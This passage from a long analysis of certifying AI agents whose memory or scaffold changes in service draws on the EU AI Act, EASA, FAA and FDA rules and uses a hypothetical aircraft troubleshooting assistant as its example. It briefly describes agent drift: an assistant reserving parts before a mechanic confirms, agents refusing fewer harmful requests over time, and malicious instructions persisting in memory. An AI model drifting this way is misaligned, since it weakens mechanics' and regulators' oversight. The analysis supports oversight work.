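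Recital 128 describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This wording doesn't mention parameters, and it fits the troubleshooting assistant well, which has changed how it ranks causes without anyone reprogramming it. EU product law therefore seems to count learning with frozen weights as learning, and it also provides a way to approve it. EASA's guidance, by contrast, defines online learning in terms of parameters and excludes it from its scope.

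Article 15(4) also requires developers of these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and to take measures against such feedback loops. The assistant faces this risk because mechanics may replace a good valve on its advice and then record the valve as the cause. A provider could describe the notebook in full under Article 43(4) and still breach Article 15(4) if the assistant couldn't distinguish a confirmed diagnosis from a recommendation that someone had merely followed.

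The Act relies heavily on the provider's own judgement. For seven of the eight areas on the list of high-risk purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body. It writes the plan, decides whether it is adequate and later judges whether a change was within it. CERRE points out that providers also choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which affects how much reassessment they face later. National authorities can challenge these decisions after release, but nobody outside the company has to approve the plan beforehand.

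### Application dates and older systems

In April, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the essential requirements were already binding and that they expected enforcement for high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since moved the dates.

| Date | What applies |
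|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110, including Article 108 on aviation |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems with a listed high-risk purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of the regulated product they belong to |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

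Systems released before the relevant date, except those intended for public authorities, come under the requirements only if their designs later change significantly. The provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. This is a second test of whether a system is still the same, and it is worded differently from Article 3(23).

An agent's memory could grow without triggering a new assessment. Suppose a company releases a recruitment agent with a notebook in November 2027. Two years later, the agent's advice might be very different, but the company could argue that the design had not changed because it had always included a notebook. The argument would be much weaker if the agent had rewritten its own scaffold, because program code is plainly part of the design.

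### How the Act reaches aviation

Aviation has its own approval system, and most of the Act doesn't apply to it directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of that regulation and kept the sector's existing authorities and approval procedures.

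The duty refers to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15. The Commission must therefore consider the rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4). Article 43(4) is in Section 5, and the definition of substantial modification is in Article 3, so Article 108 extends neither to aviation. An aircraft manufacturer can't cite Article 43(4) to justify a system that keeps learning. EASA would have to propose an equivalent provision.

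The EU's aviation certification rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, structural strength, reliability or operation, and as major otherwise. A manufacturer needs a completely new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that it must produce almost all the evidence of compliance again. This scale is finer than the AI Act's, but it also depends on somebody proposing a change and submitting it for classification.

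### A memory that the provider foresaw and tested

Nannini and colleagues divide an agent's changes into three groups. The first is anticipated adaptation, which includes learning from context within a session, retrieving documents, and choosing tools from a documented catalogue. They argue that none of this is a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.

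This is a sensible reading of Article 3(23), but it matters what exactly the provider foresaw. "The assistant will learn from completed repairs" describes a mechanism without limiting its effects. Article 43(4) refers to changes in performance as well as changes to the system, and CERRE adds that changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. A useful description might read as follows:

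- Notes may change the order of the causes that the manual lists for a fault.
- Notes may not add a cause or remove a check that the manual requires.
- On a fixed set of 500 test questions, the true cause must remain among the first three suggestions at least 90% of the time.

The assistant's July advice changed only the order of the causes, so it would fall within this description if it still passed the third condition. If a note led the assistant to omit a leak test, that change would fall outside the description. The provider would also have to plan for deletions, because removing a note can change the advice as much as adding one. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority expects strict retention periods for agent memory and a technical means of erasing personal data.

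*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated credit-screening agent. The weights stay fixed. The agent may change only its instructions, its tool logic and how it combines tested components, and each change requires a recorded test before it takes effect. The proposal still depends on these tests catching harmful changes.

Even a change that the approval covers can cause trouble for users. *Update Opacity* by Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discusses cases where an expert can't explain why a system now gives a different output for the same input. A mechanic who learned in January that the assistant suggests the sensor first may misjudge its advice in July if the assistant has changed since then, even though no rule requires a new assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users about a change only when it passes a set threshold, since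 reporting every new note would make the important changes easy to miss.

### A memory that shifts the agent's role

Suppose mechanics start asking the assistant whether an aircraft can fly with a fault until the weekend. It answers cautiously at first, then saves notes about which answers the mechanics found useful. By December it regularly gives opinions on whether aircraft are fit to fly, a task nobody tested it on in January.

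The Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends and specifies in its documents, which still describe a troubleshooting assistant. An agent can't change its intended purpose merely by starting to do different work, although the airline might change it by adopting the new use. An inspector would have a better case under the other half of the definition of substantial modification, by arguing that the accuracy tests and oversight arrangements no longer match what the assistant does.

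CERRE identifies a related problem with assigning responsibility. A company that turns a general assistant into a recruitment tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But an agent with access to a company's files may start to contribute to hiring decisions even though no one deployed it for that purpose. The rule assigns responsibility to whoever modified the system's purpose, and in this case there may be no such person.

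Nannini and colleagues place persistent memory that shifts an agent's role in their hardest group, emergent drift. They treat the remaining group, continuous learning that updates the weights, as a candidate for substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it. The troubleshooting assistant could fall into two of their groups, because its notes are persistent memory but reach the model through retrieval, which belongs to the first group. An inspector can therefore classify the change only by its effect.

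Timing is also difficult. The Act took the idea of substantial modification from EU product law. The Commission's guide to product rules has a three-part test for software changes: whether the change altered the product's original functions or performance in a way that the risk assessment did not anticipate, whether it changed the hazard or raised the risk, and whether someone then made the changed product available or put it into service. Nannini and colleagues explain that this test suits firmware updates, but a growing memory has no release date, and nobody supplies the product a second time. They regard this mismatch as the deepest tension in the current rules.

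Gradual change can also go unnoticed if each check compares the system only with its previous state. Suppose the assistant's accuracy starts at 92% and falls by 0.8 points a month, and the provider investigates any monthly fall of more than one point. After eleven months accuracy is 83.2%, and the provider has not investigated. If it instead compared each result with the original 92% and investigated any total loss of more than three points, it would investigate after four months. Nannini and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour with the original assessment and taking regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and policies. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic review of whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to providers' costs.

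### New uses of tools that nobody planned

Suppose the airline gives the assistant tools for searching manuals, checking stock and drafting work orders. After some months, the assistant begins to reserve a valve and draft the work order before the mechanic has accepted the diagnosis. All the tools are in the approved catalogue, but no one has considered this combination.

A list of tools gives little indication of how an agent will combine them. With 12 tools, there are 22,620 possible sequences of one to four calls, not counting the different inputs the agent could give each tool. A provider could test a sample of these sequences and forbid particular actions, such as ordering a part without confirmation, but couldn't describe every useful sequence in advance.

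If the new habit weakens the mechanic's control over the repair, it affects compliance with the human oversight requirement. The provider did not foresee it, so this is the clearest substantial modification of the three cases, if the system has actually changed. The assistant may already have been able to do this in January, in which case the original assessment missed an existing behaviour.

To check whether the assistant would have reserved valves when it was approved, an inspector could restore the January snapshot and give it the same requests in the same setting. This test requires a saved snapshot. If the old version also reserves valves, the provider has to correct a fault in the approved system. If only the current version does, something the assistant stored has changed its behaviour.

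A change in one system can also affect other, unchanged systems. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. A planned, well-tested update to the first system could change what "high risk" means and make the alarms less reliable. Considered separately, neither system would have undergone a substantial modification. The same could happen if an airline's planning software relied on the assistant's diagnoses.

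### Whether it is still the same system

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that all these rules depend on an older philosophical problem, which is when a changed object remains the same object. Ferrario's answer for AI has three parts:

1. the system's technical function
2. its trustworthiness profile, the set of requirements that define correct functioning in its setting
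3. its trustworthiness level, an overall measure of how well it meets those requirements

A system remains the same system over time if all three stay the same. The level changes in steps, so small fluctuations don't matter. A provider would consider a new conformity assessment when the system moved from one step to another, for example from high to medium.

This fits the Act fairly well. The function corresponds roughly to intended purpose, and the profile to the high-risk requirements. But the Act has no overall measure like the third part. Ferrario's version also requires the level to stay the same, so, oddly, even a system that improved from medium to high would become a different system.

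An overall measure can also conceal a decline in one quality when another improves. If accuracy and caution count equally, an assistant that scores 85 for accuracy and 95 for caution in January, then 97 and 83 in July, averages 90 both times. Ferrario accepts some such trade-offs because reacting to every small decline would trigger too many alerts. But in the database experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, an agent submitted more correct answers while running fewer checks, and a certifier would want to know that. A provider could set a separate minimum for caution, which Ferrario's stepwise measure allows.

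Nannini and colleagues put more weight on tracing what changed. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace can't meet the Act's requirements, whatever its average score. Under Ferrario's test, an agent could count as unchanged even if its notebook had been completely rewritten, because the test needs only measurements of how well the system works. Ferrario also considers it unrealistic to expect providers to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI. Nannini and colleagues' first group depends on providers anticipating changes in the behaviour they want to exempt. Neither paper gives a figure for how much an agent may change before it needs a new assessment. Ferrario leaves the weights and metrics to be justified for each setting, and Nannini and colleagues leave the thresholds to the provider.

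The Act also has no test for whether two systems that exist at the same time count as the same system. Ferrario discusses this mainly for products sold under different names, but memory makes it a problem for copies of a single product. Two airlines could install identical assistants in January and have quite different ones by July. If one assistant gives dangerous advice, the authorities have to decide whether to restrict the other, and whether safety tests at the first airline are evidence about the assistant at the second.

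By Ferrario's criterion, the two assistants are the same if their function, profile and current level match. They could match in March, differ in May and match again in July, so any conclusion about whether they are the same would need a date. They could also have equal scores but give opposite answers about the same valve. An approval that covered both would need to identify the memory as well as the product version.

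### A threshold based on training compute

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model inside the assistant. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The company becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original model. If the company can't find out that amount, it compares its own computing with a third of a fixed threshold instead.

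The limit is very high for an agent that learns in service. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would be a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴. If the airline fine-tuned the model on 800 notes of 200 tokens each, one pass would take about 10¹⁷ operations, about one 20-millionth of the limit. If the assistant only read the notes, it would use no training compute.

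Changes made without training can matter more than training. In experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, an agent gained more from rereading its past attempts than from changing its weights. A threshold based on training compute would not capture the larger gain.

But the Commission wrote the threshold to determine who takes on the duties of a model provider, and it would make little sense to impose those duties on an airline because its assistant keeps notes. The rules on substantial modification apply separately to the whole system if it is high-risk. The gap concerns agents that are not high-risk, because they have no initial conformity assessment to compare against and their adaptation never comes near the model threshold.

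### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has longer experience with this problem. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm locked if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The distinction is about behaviour, so a system with frozen weights isn't necessarily locked. The assistant, for example, is locked only if its notes count as part of the input.

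The FDA also proposed a way to approve changes in advance, the predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley summarise its original two parts as a specification of the changes that the manufacturer expects and a protocol for making them safely. Congress gave the plans a legal basis in 2022. In guidance that it completed in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts:

- a description of each planned modification
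- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it
- an assessment of its benefits and risks

The manufacturer also has to state whether software will make the changes automatically or with a person involved, and whether all devices will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own site. Stating whether changes are shared or local would be useful for the two airlines, whose assistants diverge because each learns from local repairs. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use, so a similar plan for the assistants could cover ranking causes better, but not going beyond troubleshooting to decide whether aircraft can fly.

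Both the FDA and the EU accept planned change, but the FDA reviews the plan, while the AI Act leaves that review to the provider in most of its listed areas. The FDA also expects the plan to describe specific modifications that the manufacturer can test. An agent that writes free-text notes would be hard to fit into such a plan unless the manufacturer limited what the notes could affect. Other US regulators do not yet have comparable rules. Akhtyamov reports that the banking authorities, for example, left generative and agentic AI out of scope when they revised their model risk guidance in April 2026.

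### Triggers in developers' safety frameworks

Frontier developers have voluntary frameworks, which they revise often, that set out when they test a model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers agentic systems that substantially raise the frontier of capability. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, if the change means that earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include significant new features, so a new form of memory or a powerful tool could trigger another evaluation.

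Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since revised, called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Both triggers measured accumulated progress, so a single new tool would not necessarily lead to an assessment, though better scaffolds would presumably count towards the second trigger.

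The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is more explicit. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk agree to update their safety reports when they have reason to think that the existing justification no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in a model's capabilities through access to additional tools and in how other systems use the model.

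These triggers work best when the developer makes the change. A developer can evaluate a memory feature before launch, but it would have to simulate the notes that customers will accumulate over the following year. The model developer may never see the airline's notebook, and one customer's notes would hardly count as a change in frontier capability. The airline or the assistant's provider would have to detect changes caused by the notes, and neither is bound by the model developer's framework.

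## The argument that agent adaptation is unverified learning

An agent's notes can change its behaviour without setting off any of these triggers, so it remains an open question whether the change counts as learning after certification. The argument that it counts has four premises, illustrated here with the troubleshooting assistant.

1. Approval rests on evidence about a defined configuration in a declared domain. In January, the regulator had test results for the assistant with the notebook it had at the time.
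2. Adaptation changes how the system responds to the same new input. A new input is one whose answer the notes do not contain, such as an overheat warning on an aircraft that appears in none of them. In January the assistant would have put the sensor first for that aircraft. In July it puts the valve first.
3. The change comes from operational experience and can last. The notes record this airline's repairs, and they stay in the notebook until someone deletes them.
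4. The approval evidence did not cover the changed state. Nobody tested the assistant with eleven notes that blame the valve.

Therefore, adaptation is learning outside the verified process.

Premises 2 and 3 support calling the change learning, because it lasts, affects cases beyond those in the notes and comes from the system's own operation. Premises 1 and 4 support calling it unverified. The conclusion is only that evidence is missing. The July advice could still be better than the January advice, and the change could fall outside EASA's definition of online learning.

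Premise 1 is fairly easy to support. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", including evidence of configuration control. EASA also includes performance monitoring, so an approval no longer rests only on tests from before release, but the premise still applies because monitoring needs a baseline. An airline that measures 88% accuracy in July has to know which configuration scored 92% in January. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA similarly lets designers use data from service to train a better version, but expects each new version to go through safety assurance.

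### Memory as another input

An applicant could reply that the assistant never changed, because it computes the same function f(x, m; θ₀) in July as in January and the notebook m is only part of the input. If the applicant declares the notebook in the operational design domain, along with fault codes and aircraft types, a fuller notebook changes the system no more than a darker runway changes a camera network.

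An agent may still be learning even if its notebook counts as an input. *Memento-Skills* accepts that with frozen weights "all adaptation must come from the input" and still describes its agent as learning. The objection matters more for premise 4, because if the July notebook is an input, evidence about the declared domain might already cover it.

One possible answer is that a notebook has too many possible states to test. Even a very simple notebook, with 200 notes that each answer one question with yes or no, can be in 2²⁰⁰ states, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years to test them all.

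This count proves very little, because nobody tests learned systems by trying every possible input. A 12-megapixel camera recording three colours per pixel, at 256 levels each, can produce 2 to the power of 288 million different images. EASA still expects that applicants can make a case for a network that reads them. According to mefby, EASA concedes in its 2026 draft that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and uses the declared domain as a "proxy" for tracing each output to a requirement.

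Testing always relies on untested cases behaving like the tested ones. If the assistant's advice depended only on how many of the 200 answers were yes, the 2²⁰⁰ states would reduce to 201, and an engineer could quickly test them all. Random sampling can also bound the failure rate, however many notebooks are possible. If an applicant draws 3,000 notebooks at random, asks one random question with each and sees no failure, the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

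The test notebooks do have to resemble the ones airlines will have, so an applicant in January would have to simulate July's notebooks, including wrong diagnoses and entries written during hurried shifts.

Notebooks are also harder to test than camera images, because an airline keeps the same notebook for months and uses it for every question, whereas a camera takes a new picture many times a second. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 could therefore mean that every airline gets one bad answer in 1,000, or that one airline in 1,000 gets only bad answers. To tell these apart, the applicant has to test many notebooks as well as many questions. Asking 300 questions with each of ten notebooks also makes 3,000 tests, but if no notebook fails, the applicant can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of notebooks are bad.

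Regularity is also harder to establish for text. EASA calls a model stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output:

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

For a camera image, the distance on the left can be the total difference in pixel values. For notes, counting changed words would be almost useless, because "replace the valve" and "do not replace the valve" differ by only two words. An embedding model could measure distance in meaning instead, but the applicant would then have to verify the embedding model. Even irrelevant text can matter, as the added trivia did in the prompt experiment with GPT-5 Mini.

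The objection is right in principle. If an applicant declares the notebook in the domain and tests a representative range of notebooks, premise 4 is false for notebooks in that range. But premise 4 still holds if the applicant tests only the January notebook, because the declaration then changes only the documentation.

### Whether notes are only a memo

Some researchers would accept that the July state is untested but deny that the assistant has learned anything. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare an agent's notes to a diary in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. A person has to look up a lesson written in a diary, but can use a lesson they have absorbed anywhere. An agent's weights never change, so if it loses its notes, it is back where it started, however long it has worked.

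Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on what notes can achieve. Suppose a task involves combining pairs of concepts, such as two faults that occur together, and there are k concepts. Suppose also that a frozen model that reads stored examples gets at most a share α of the unseen pairs right. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, the store has to hold at least

n ≥ (1 − δ − α) / (1 − α) × k(k − 1)/2

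pairs. With 50 concepts there are 1,225 pairs. If α is 60% and the target is 90%, the store needs at least 919 of them, three-quarters of the total. A model that trained its weights on the examples could need far fewer if the pairs followed a simple rule. But if the frozen model already gets 90% of unseen pairs right, the formula gives zero and notes are at no disadvantage. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they have no test on frontier models with equal computing power on both sides.

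The theorem offers a certifier little reassurance, because it limits how many answers the notes can correct but not how many they can change. A notebook with 100 pairs could change the advice on every other pair, and if the model gets only 60% of unseen pairs right, much of that advice will be wrong.

The diary comparison also fits the assistant poorly, because its scaffold looks up the relevant notes before every answer. Xu and colleagues themselves write that an agent with memory may improve substantially, and that a malicious instruction can survive from one session to the next if the agent saves it automatically. An airline relies on the whole agent, so a measure of how the model would perform without its notes is of little use to it. The regulator's problem stays the same even if "learning" is reserved for changes in weights, because the conclusion can say "lasting change from experience"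 instead.

As Xu and colleagues point out, people can inspect and delete notes more easily than they can undo training. This advantage may justify a lighter approval process for notes than for weight updates, but a readable note can still have an effect that nobody has tested.

### Verifying the ability to adapt

Another objection to premise 4 is that the trained model could already adapt in January. Small transformers can carry out a learning algorithm with fixed weights, and a large model may do something similar when it reads notes. If engineers verified that ability before release, they would not need to verify each adaptation, just as they don't need a new approval every time a navigation filter updates its estimate.

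The FAA takes much the same view of what it calls learning AI. Because nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps changing, it expects safety assurance to "address the learning itself". But it also says such systems are still being researched. An applicant could therefore reasonably set out to assure the learning itself, but the usual tests would not be enough to do it.

The evidence would have to take the form of a proof by induction, or a statistical approximation to one. Let M be a set of acceptable notebooks and W the procedure that writes notes. The applicant has to show three things:

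- The notebook on the day of approval is in M.
- If a notebook is in M and any permitted repair record arrives, the notebook that W produces is also in M.
- With any notebook in M, the assistant's answers meet the requirements throughout the declared domain.

If the notebook stores only the causes of the last twenty repairs, and each cause is one of five options, the second condition holds automatically, because each new repair leaves another list of twenty causes drawn from the same five. If a language model writes notes in free text, the applicant has to test how the model writes notes as well as how it reads them. The applicant also has to test the search that chooses which notes the model reads, and any background process that merges notes.

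The repair records need as much attention as the model. An applicant might feed the assistant 1,000 past repairs with confirmed causes, one by one, and find that its advice improves. In service, though, the advice influences the records. Suppose the valve is at fault in 20 of 100 overheat warnings. If mechanics follow the assistant's advice and replace a good valve in 24 of the other 80 cases, then record the valve as the cause, the notebook will list the valve as the cause 44 times instead of 20. A test with confirmed causes can't reveal this error, so the applicant would need a simulation in which the advice affects the next record, or a trial with real mechanics.

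An applicant should also be careful about treating a high score on clean records as success. A model that is very good at following correct notes may be just as good at following wrong ones, so the score is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave with the errors an ordinary workshop makes. The FAA warns more generally that learning AI may pick up information that is inaccurate or doesn't generalise.

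If an applicant produced all this evidence, the argument would no longer apply to its system. Adaptation would still be learning, but within a verified process. Even thorough testing of the frozen model with empty memory leaves most of the verification still to be done.

### State in ordinary software

Nearly all useful software has state, meaning stored information that affects its later behaviour. An airline's maintenance program might count an aircraft's flight hours and call for an inspection at 600. In May it reports that no inspection is due, and in June the same query returns that one is. The change comes from operation and lasts until someone resets the counter. If premises 2 and 3 covered this program, most approved software would count as learning systems, which would be absurd.

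Premise 2 concerns new inputs, so it excludes the counter. The counter for one aircraft affects only the answer about that aircraft, whereas the notes about eleven repairs affect advice on aircraft that were not among those repaired.

A more basic difference is that somebody decided in advance what the counter should do. It must call for an inspection at 600 hours, and a tester can check it at 599, 600 and 601. There is no such requirement for what the assistant should advise after eleven notes about a valve. The FAA distinguishes learned from learning AI in a similar way, by whether the algorithm is "under the direct control of the designer" or adapts in the operating environment.

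Developers could give the assistant such a requirement, for example that it must put a cause first after ten confirmed repairs with that cause. A simple program could then keep the count, testers could check it at nine, ten and eleven repairs, and the notebook would be ordinary state. But the notebook would also lose much of its value, because the airline wants the assistant to notice patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for.

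The objection succeeds against a careless version of the argument that counts any change of state as learning. Against the version above, it mainly helps separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Some agent memories, such as a saved preference for metric units, are like the flight-hours counter, which changes state without learning.

### Pilots and engineers who learn on the job

Mechanics keep their licences as they continue to learn after the exam, and airlines depend on that learning and pay more for it. It might therefore seem unfair to accept a mechanic's experience of worn valves but treat the assistant's notes on the same repairs as a problem for certification.

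*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes two traditions of certification. Authorities certify tools to work within set parameters under proper care, while they certify people by examining their understanding and skills, possibly continuously. An assistant that accumulates notes in persistent memory is a tool that changes somewhat as a person does, so it is reasonable to ask which parts of the way we certify people would apply to it.

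Recurrent checks like those used for people would also work well for the assistant. European airline pilots normally fly a proficiency check every six months, so authorities do verify learning after the licence. Six months would be a long interval for the assistant, which would add about 3,600 notes in that time at 20 repairs a day. But it is much easier to test than a mechanic. An airline could ask it 500 questions every night and restore an earlier notebook if the results were poor. The FAA mentions recurrent certification as one of the new rules that learning AI may need.

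The exam would have to differ from one for people. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains that a written exam works for people because their memory is limited and they have to reason about the subject. Software could memorise the answers without being able to apply them. The airline would therefore have to keep its test questions out of the notebook and replace them regularly.

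A licensing exam also leaves out much that examiners can assume. Nobody tests whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, or can tell that an unfamiliar sound is bad. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* argues that software needs an explicit assessment of such things. The seat-belt example is dated, since any current language model knows about seat belts. But examiners can also assume that a pilot will keep this common sense after another year of flying. They have less reason to assume this of an agent, because in several experiments agents refused fewer harmful requests after a period of harmless work.

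Shared training limits the damage from what individual people learn later. Mechanics follow the same approved instructions regardless of experience, and one mechanic's bad habit spreads slowly. Agents can share experience much faster, and Tablan and colleagues consider it an advantage that an organisation can give one agent's experience to any of its others. An airline with 40 maintenance stations could copy a useful note to all of them overnight, but it could copy a wrong one just as quickly. Mechanics who reach the same diagnosis also provide some independent confirmation, which would be almost entirely lost among assistants that share the same notes.

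Accountability carries over least well from mechanics to AI. A mechanic who signs for a repair is responsible for it and can lose their licence. The FAA holds that AI "is not accountable for anything", and that its designer and maintainer are, unless the law assigns the responsibility elsewhere. It tells the industry to treat AI as an algorithm and not as a person, partly because treating it as a person makes it unclear who is responsible. Responsibility is already unclear when the AI has a notebook, because the designer wrote the procedure for making notes, mechanics supplied the outcomes, and the airline decided to leave the memory on.

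EASA also relies on licensing and training to teach people what they need to know about the AI systems they use. If an assistant keeps learning after a mechanic is trained on it in January, the mechanic might not know how it behaves by July.

The comparison is evidence against the conclusion some people draw from the four premises, that regulators should never allow learning after approval, though it does not refute any of the premises themselves. Aviation lets people keep learning after approval, with regular checks, common instructions and a named person responsible for the work. The assistant could have all three, but someone would have to set them up.

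### Systems with no certificate to outgrow

Frontier models and most agents built on them don't have the sort of approval that premise 1 describes, so strictly speaking they can't learn "after certification". According to mefby, EASA's 2026 draft also leaves artificial general intelligence outside what authorities can certify at present. The argument applies only if a system has been approved, because otherwise no regulator has to decide whether adaptation has taken it beyond what the approval covers.

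Some safety-related tools may never need an approval either. In its September paper, EASA suggests that a tool may not require qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that it does if people rely on an output without that check. A mechanic who tests the valve before replacing it has verified the assistant's suggestion. Fully verifying a ranked list is harder, because the mechanic would also have to notice a cause that the assistant left out. An airline could therefore wrongly believe that it needs no approval because it overestimates how much its mechanics check. Growing trust in the assistant would make this more likely, since people tend to check less when a tool has usually been right.

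A weaker version of the argument applies even when there is no certificate. Developers of frontier models publish safety test results, and customers rely on them when choosing a product. Those tests also cover a particular model, usually with a particular scaffold and without the notes an agent might store during a year of work for a customer. If "safety claim" replaces "approval" in premises 1 and 4, the conclusion is that a customer who still relies on the release-day results is using evidence about a different state of the system. Nobody has broken a rule, but the customer may be as badly informed as an airline with an outdated approval.

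### Verdicts on five kinds of change

The table applies the argument to five kinds of change that occur during use. The verdicts are this reference's analysis, not a regulator's. "The letter of the exclusion" means the wording of EASA's 2024 guidance. The reason for the exclusion is that a system's own operation can put it in a state that the approval evidence does not cover.

| Change in use | Under the letter of the exclusion? | Under the reason for it? | Weakest premise |
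|---|---|---|---|
| Long context, cleared after each session | No | Partly, and more so in longer sessions | 3, because the change does not last |
| Curated retrieval from official documents | No | No, but the airline still has to control the documents | 3, because the change does not come from the system's operation |
| Self-written memory | No, on a literal reading | Yes | 4, because an applicant could test a representative range of notebooks |
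| Self-modified scaffold | No, unless it adds a model that trains in service | Yes | 4, but only if the agent chooses among versions that engineers have tested |
| Weight updates in use | Yes, because the model does not stay frozen | Yes | 4, because an applicant could verify the update rule; 3 if the weights reset after each session |

Two of these verdicts depend heavily on how the operator runs the system. An agent whose session stays open for weeks is closer to the row for self-written memory, as is a retrieval library that takes in work orders from repairs based on the assistant's advice.

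The wording of the exclusion doesn't cover self-written memory or self-modified scaffolds, though the reason for it applies to both. This gap matters more for memory, because an inspector can already stop a permanent scaffold rewrite as an unapproved design change.

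## Ways to approve a system that keeps changing

At least five designs would let a regulator approve the troubleshooting assistant with some control over its memory. They differ mainly in what the applicant must show beforehand and in how soon a lesson from one repair can affect the next.

| Design | Evidence the applicant needs | What the airline gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Erase all state after every session | Tests of whole sessions, up to the longest permitted | All learning between sessions |
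| Freeze the memory and release it in versions | A full set of tests for each version | Speed, because a lesson waits for the next release |
| Approve a bounded range of memory states | Tests or a proof that cover the whole range | Lessons that the permitted format can't express |
| Approve the update procedure, with a test for every change | Evidence that the test stops harmful changes over a long series | Good changes that the test rejects |
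| Limit the consequences with an independent monitor and a fallback | Tests of the monitor and the fallback, and of their independence from the agent | Good advice that falls outside the limits |

### Erasing the memory or freezing it

An agent that erases everything it has learned after each task is the easiest to approve. Ding and colleagues point out that its designers can reason about safety one episode at a time. Mechanics would be using the same assistant in July that the regulator approved in January. But it would still tell them to check the sensor first, even after eleven repairs in which the valve was at fault.

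A frozen, versioned memory keeps some of the benefit. The assistant drafts notes after each repair but reads only the notes in the current release. Every three months, say, engineers review the drafts, test a new notebook and release it. At 20 repairs a day, they would have about 1,800 drafts to review, which would take 60 hours at two minutes each.

A proposal from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) would suit such releases. In *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) extend EASA's W-shaped process, which ends with testing. They add the release, deploy, operate and monitor steps from DevOps, the software industry's practice of running development and operation as a continuous loop. The neural networks stay frozen in service, and the data from monitoring feed into the next version.

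For critical systems, Christensen and colleagues suggest a fast loop in which developers iterate among themselves, and a slower one that takes only mature versions through certification and onto aircraft. A film recommender for passengers, which has no effect on safety, could update itself over the air every week. A collision avoidance system would need extensive certification for each new version, and installing an update that requires new hardware could take years. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) notes the tension between continuous improvement and certification against a fixed baseline. The slower loop resolves this tension only by making airlines wait for improvements until a new version is certified.

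Each release also needs its own tests. If an applicant asks 300 independent questions and gets no unsafe answers, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because an assistant that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this result covers only the notebook the assistant used during the test. If the assistant adds a note, the applicant has to repeat the tests or show that the note makes little difference. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions per release, which is a good reason to release infrequently.

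### Approving a range of memories

The third design lets the memory change in service, but only within limits the applicant has already shown to be safe, as with user-modifiable software. If the assistant stored only a table of how often each cause produced each fault, the lesson about the valve could take effect the same day.

The drawback is that many useful lessons don't fit the format. A mechanic may notice that the valve fails only on aircraft parked near the sea, but a table of causes has no place to record that.

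### A gate for every change: the credit-pipeline study

The fourth design approves the procedure that changes the system. The agent can keep proposing changes, but each must pass a test, called an admission gate, before it takes effect. Akhtyamov measured such a gate in October 2026 in a simulated credit pipeline where only the scaffold was allowed to change.

The simulated agent screens alerts about people who own companies. It should flag a person if the alert is of a type that counts, such as an official designation, and if the person's stake at the first layer of ownership is at least 25%. After 70% of the 23,000 alerts, the supervisor reinterprets the rule in one of three ways:

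- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some types of alert no longer count.
- The stakes along the ownership chain are now multiplied, so that owning 60% of a company that owns 30% of another counts as 18%.

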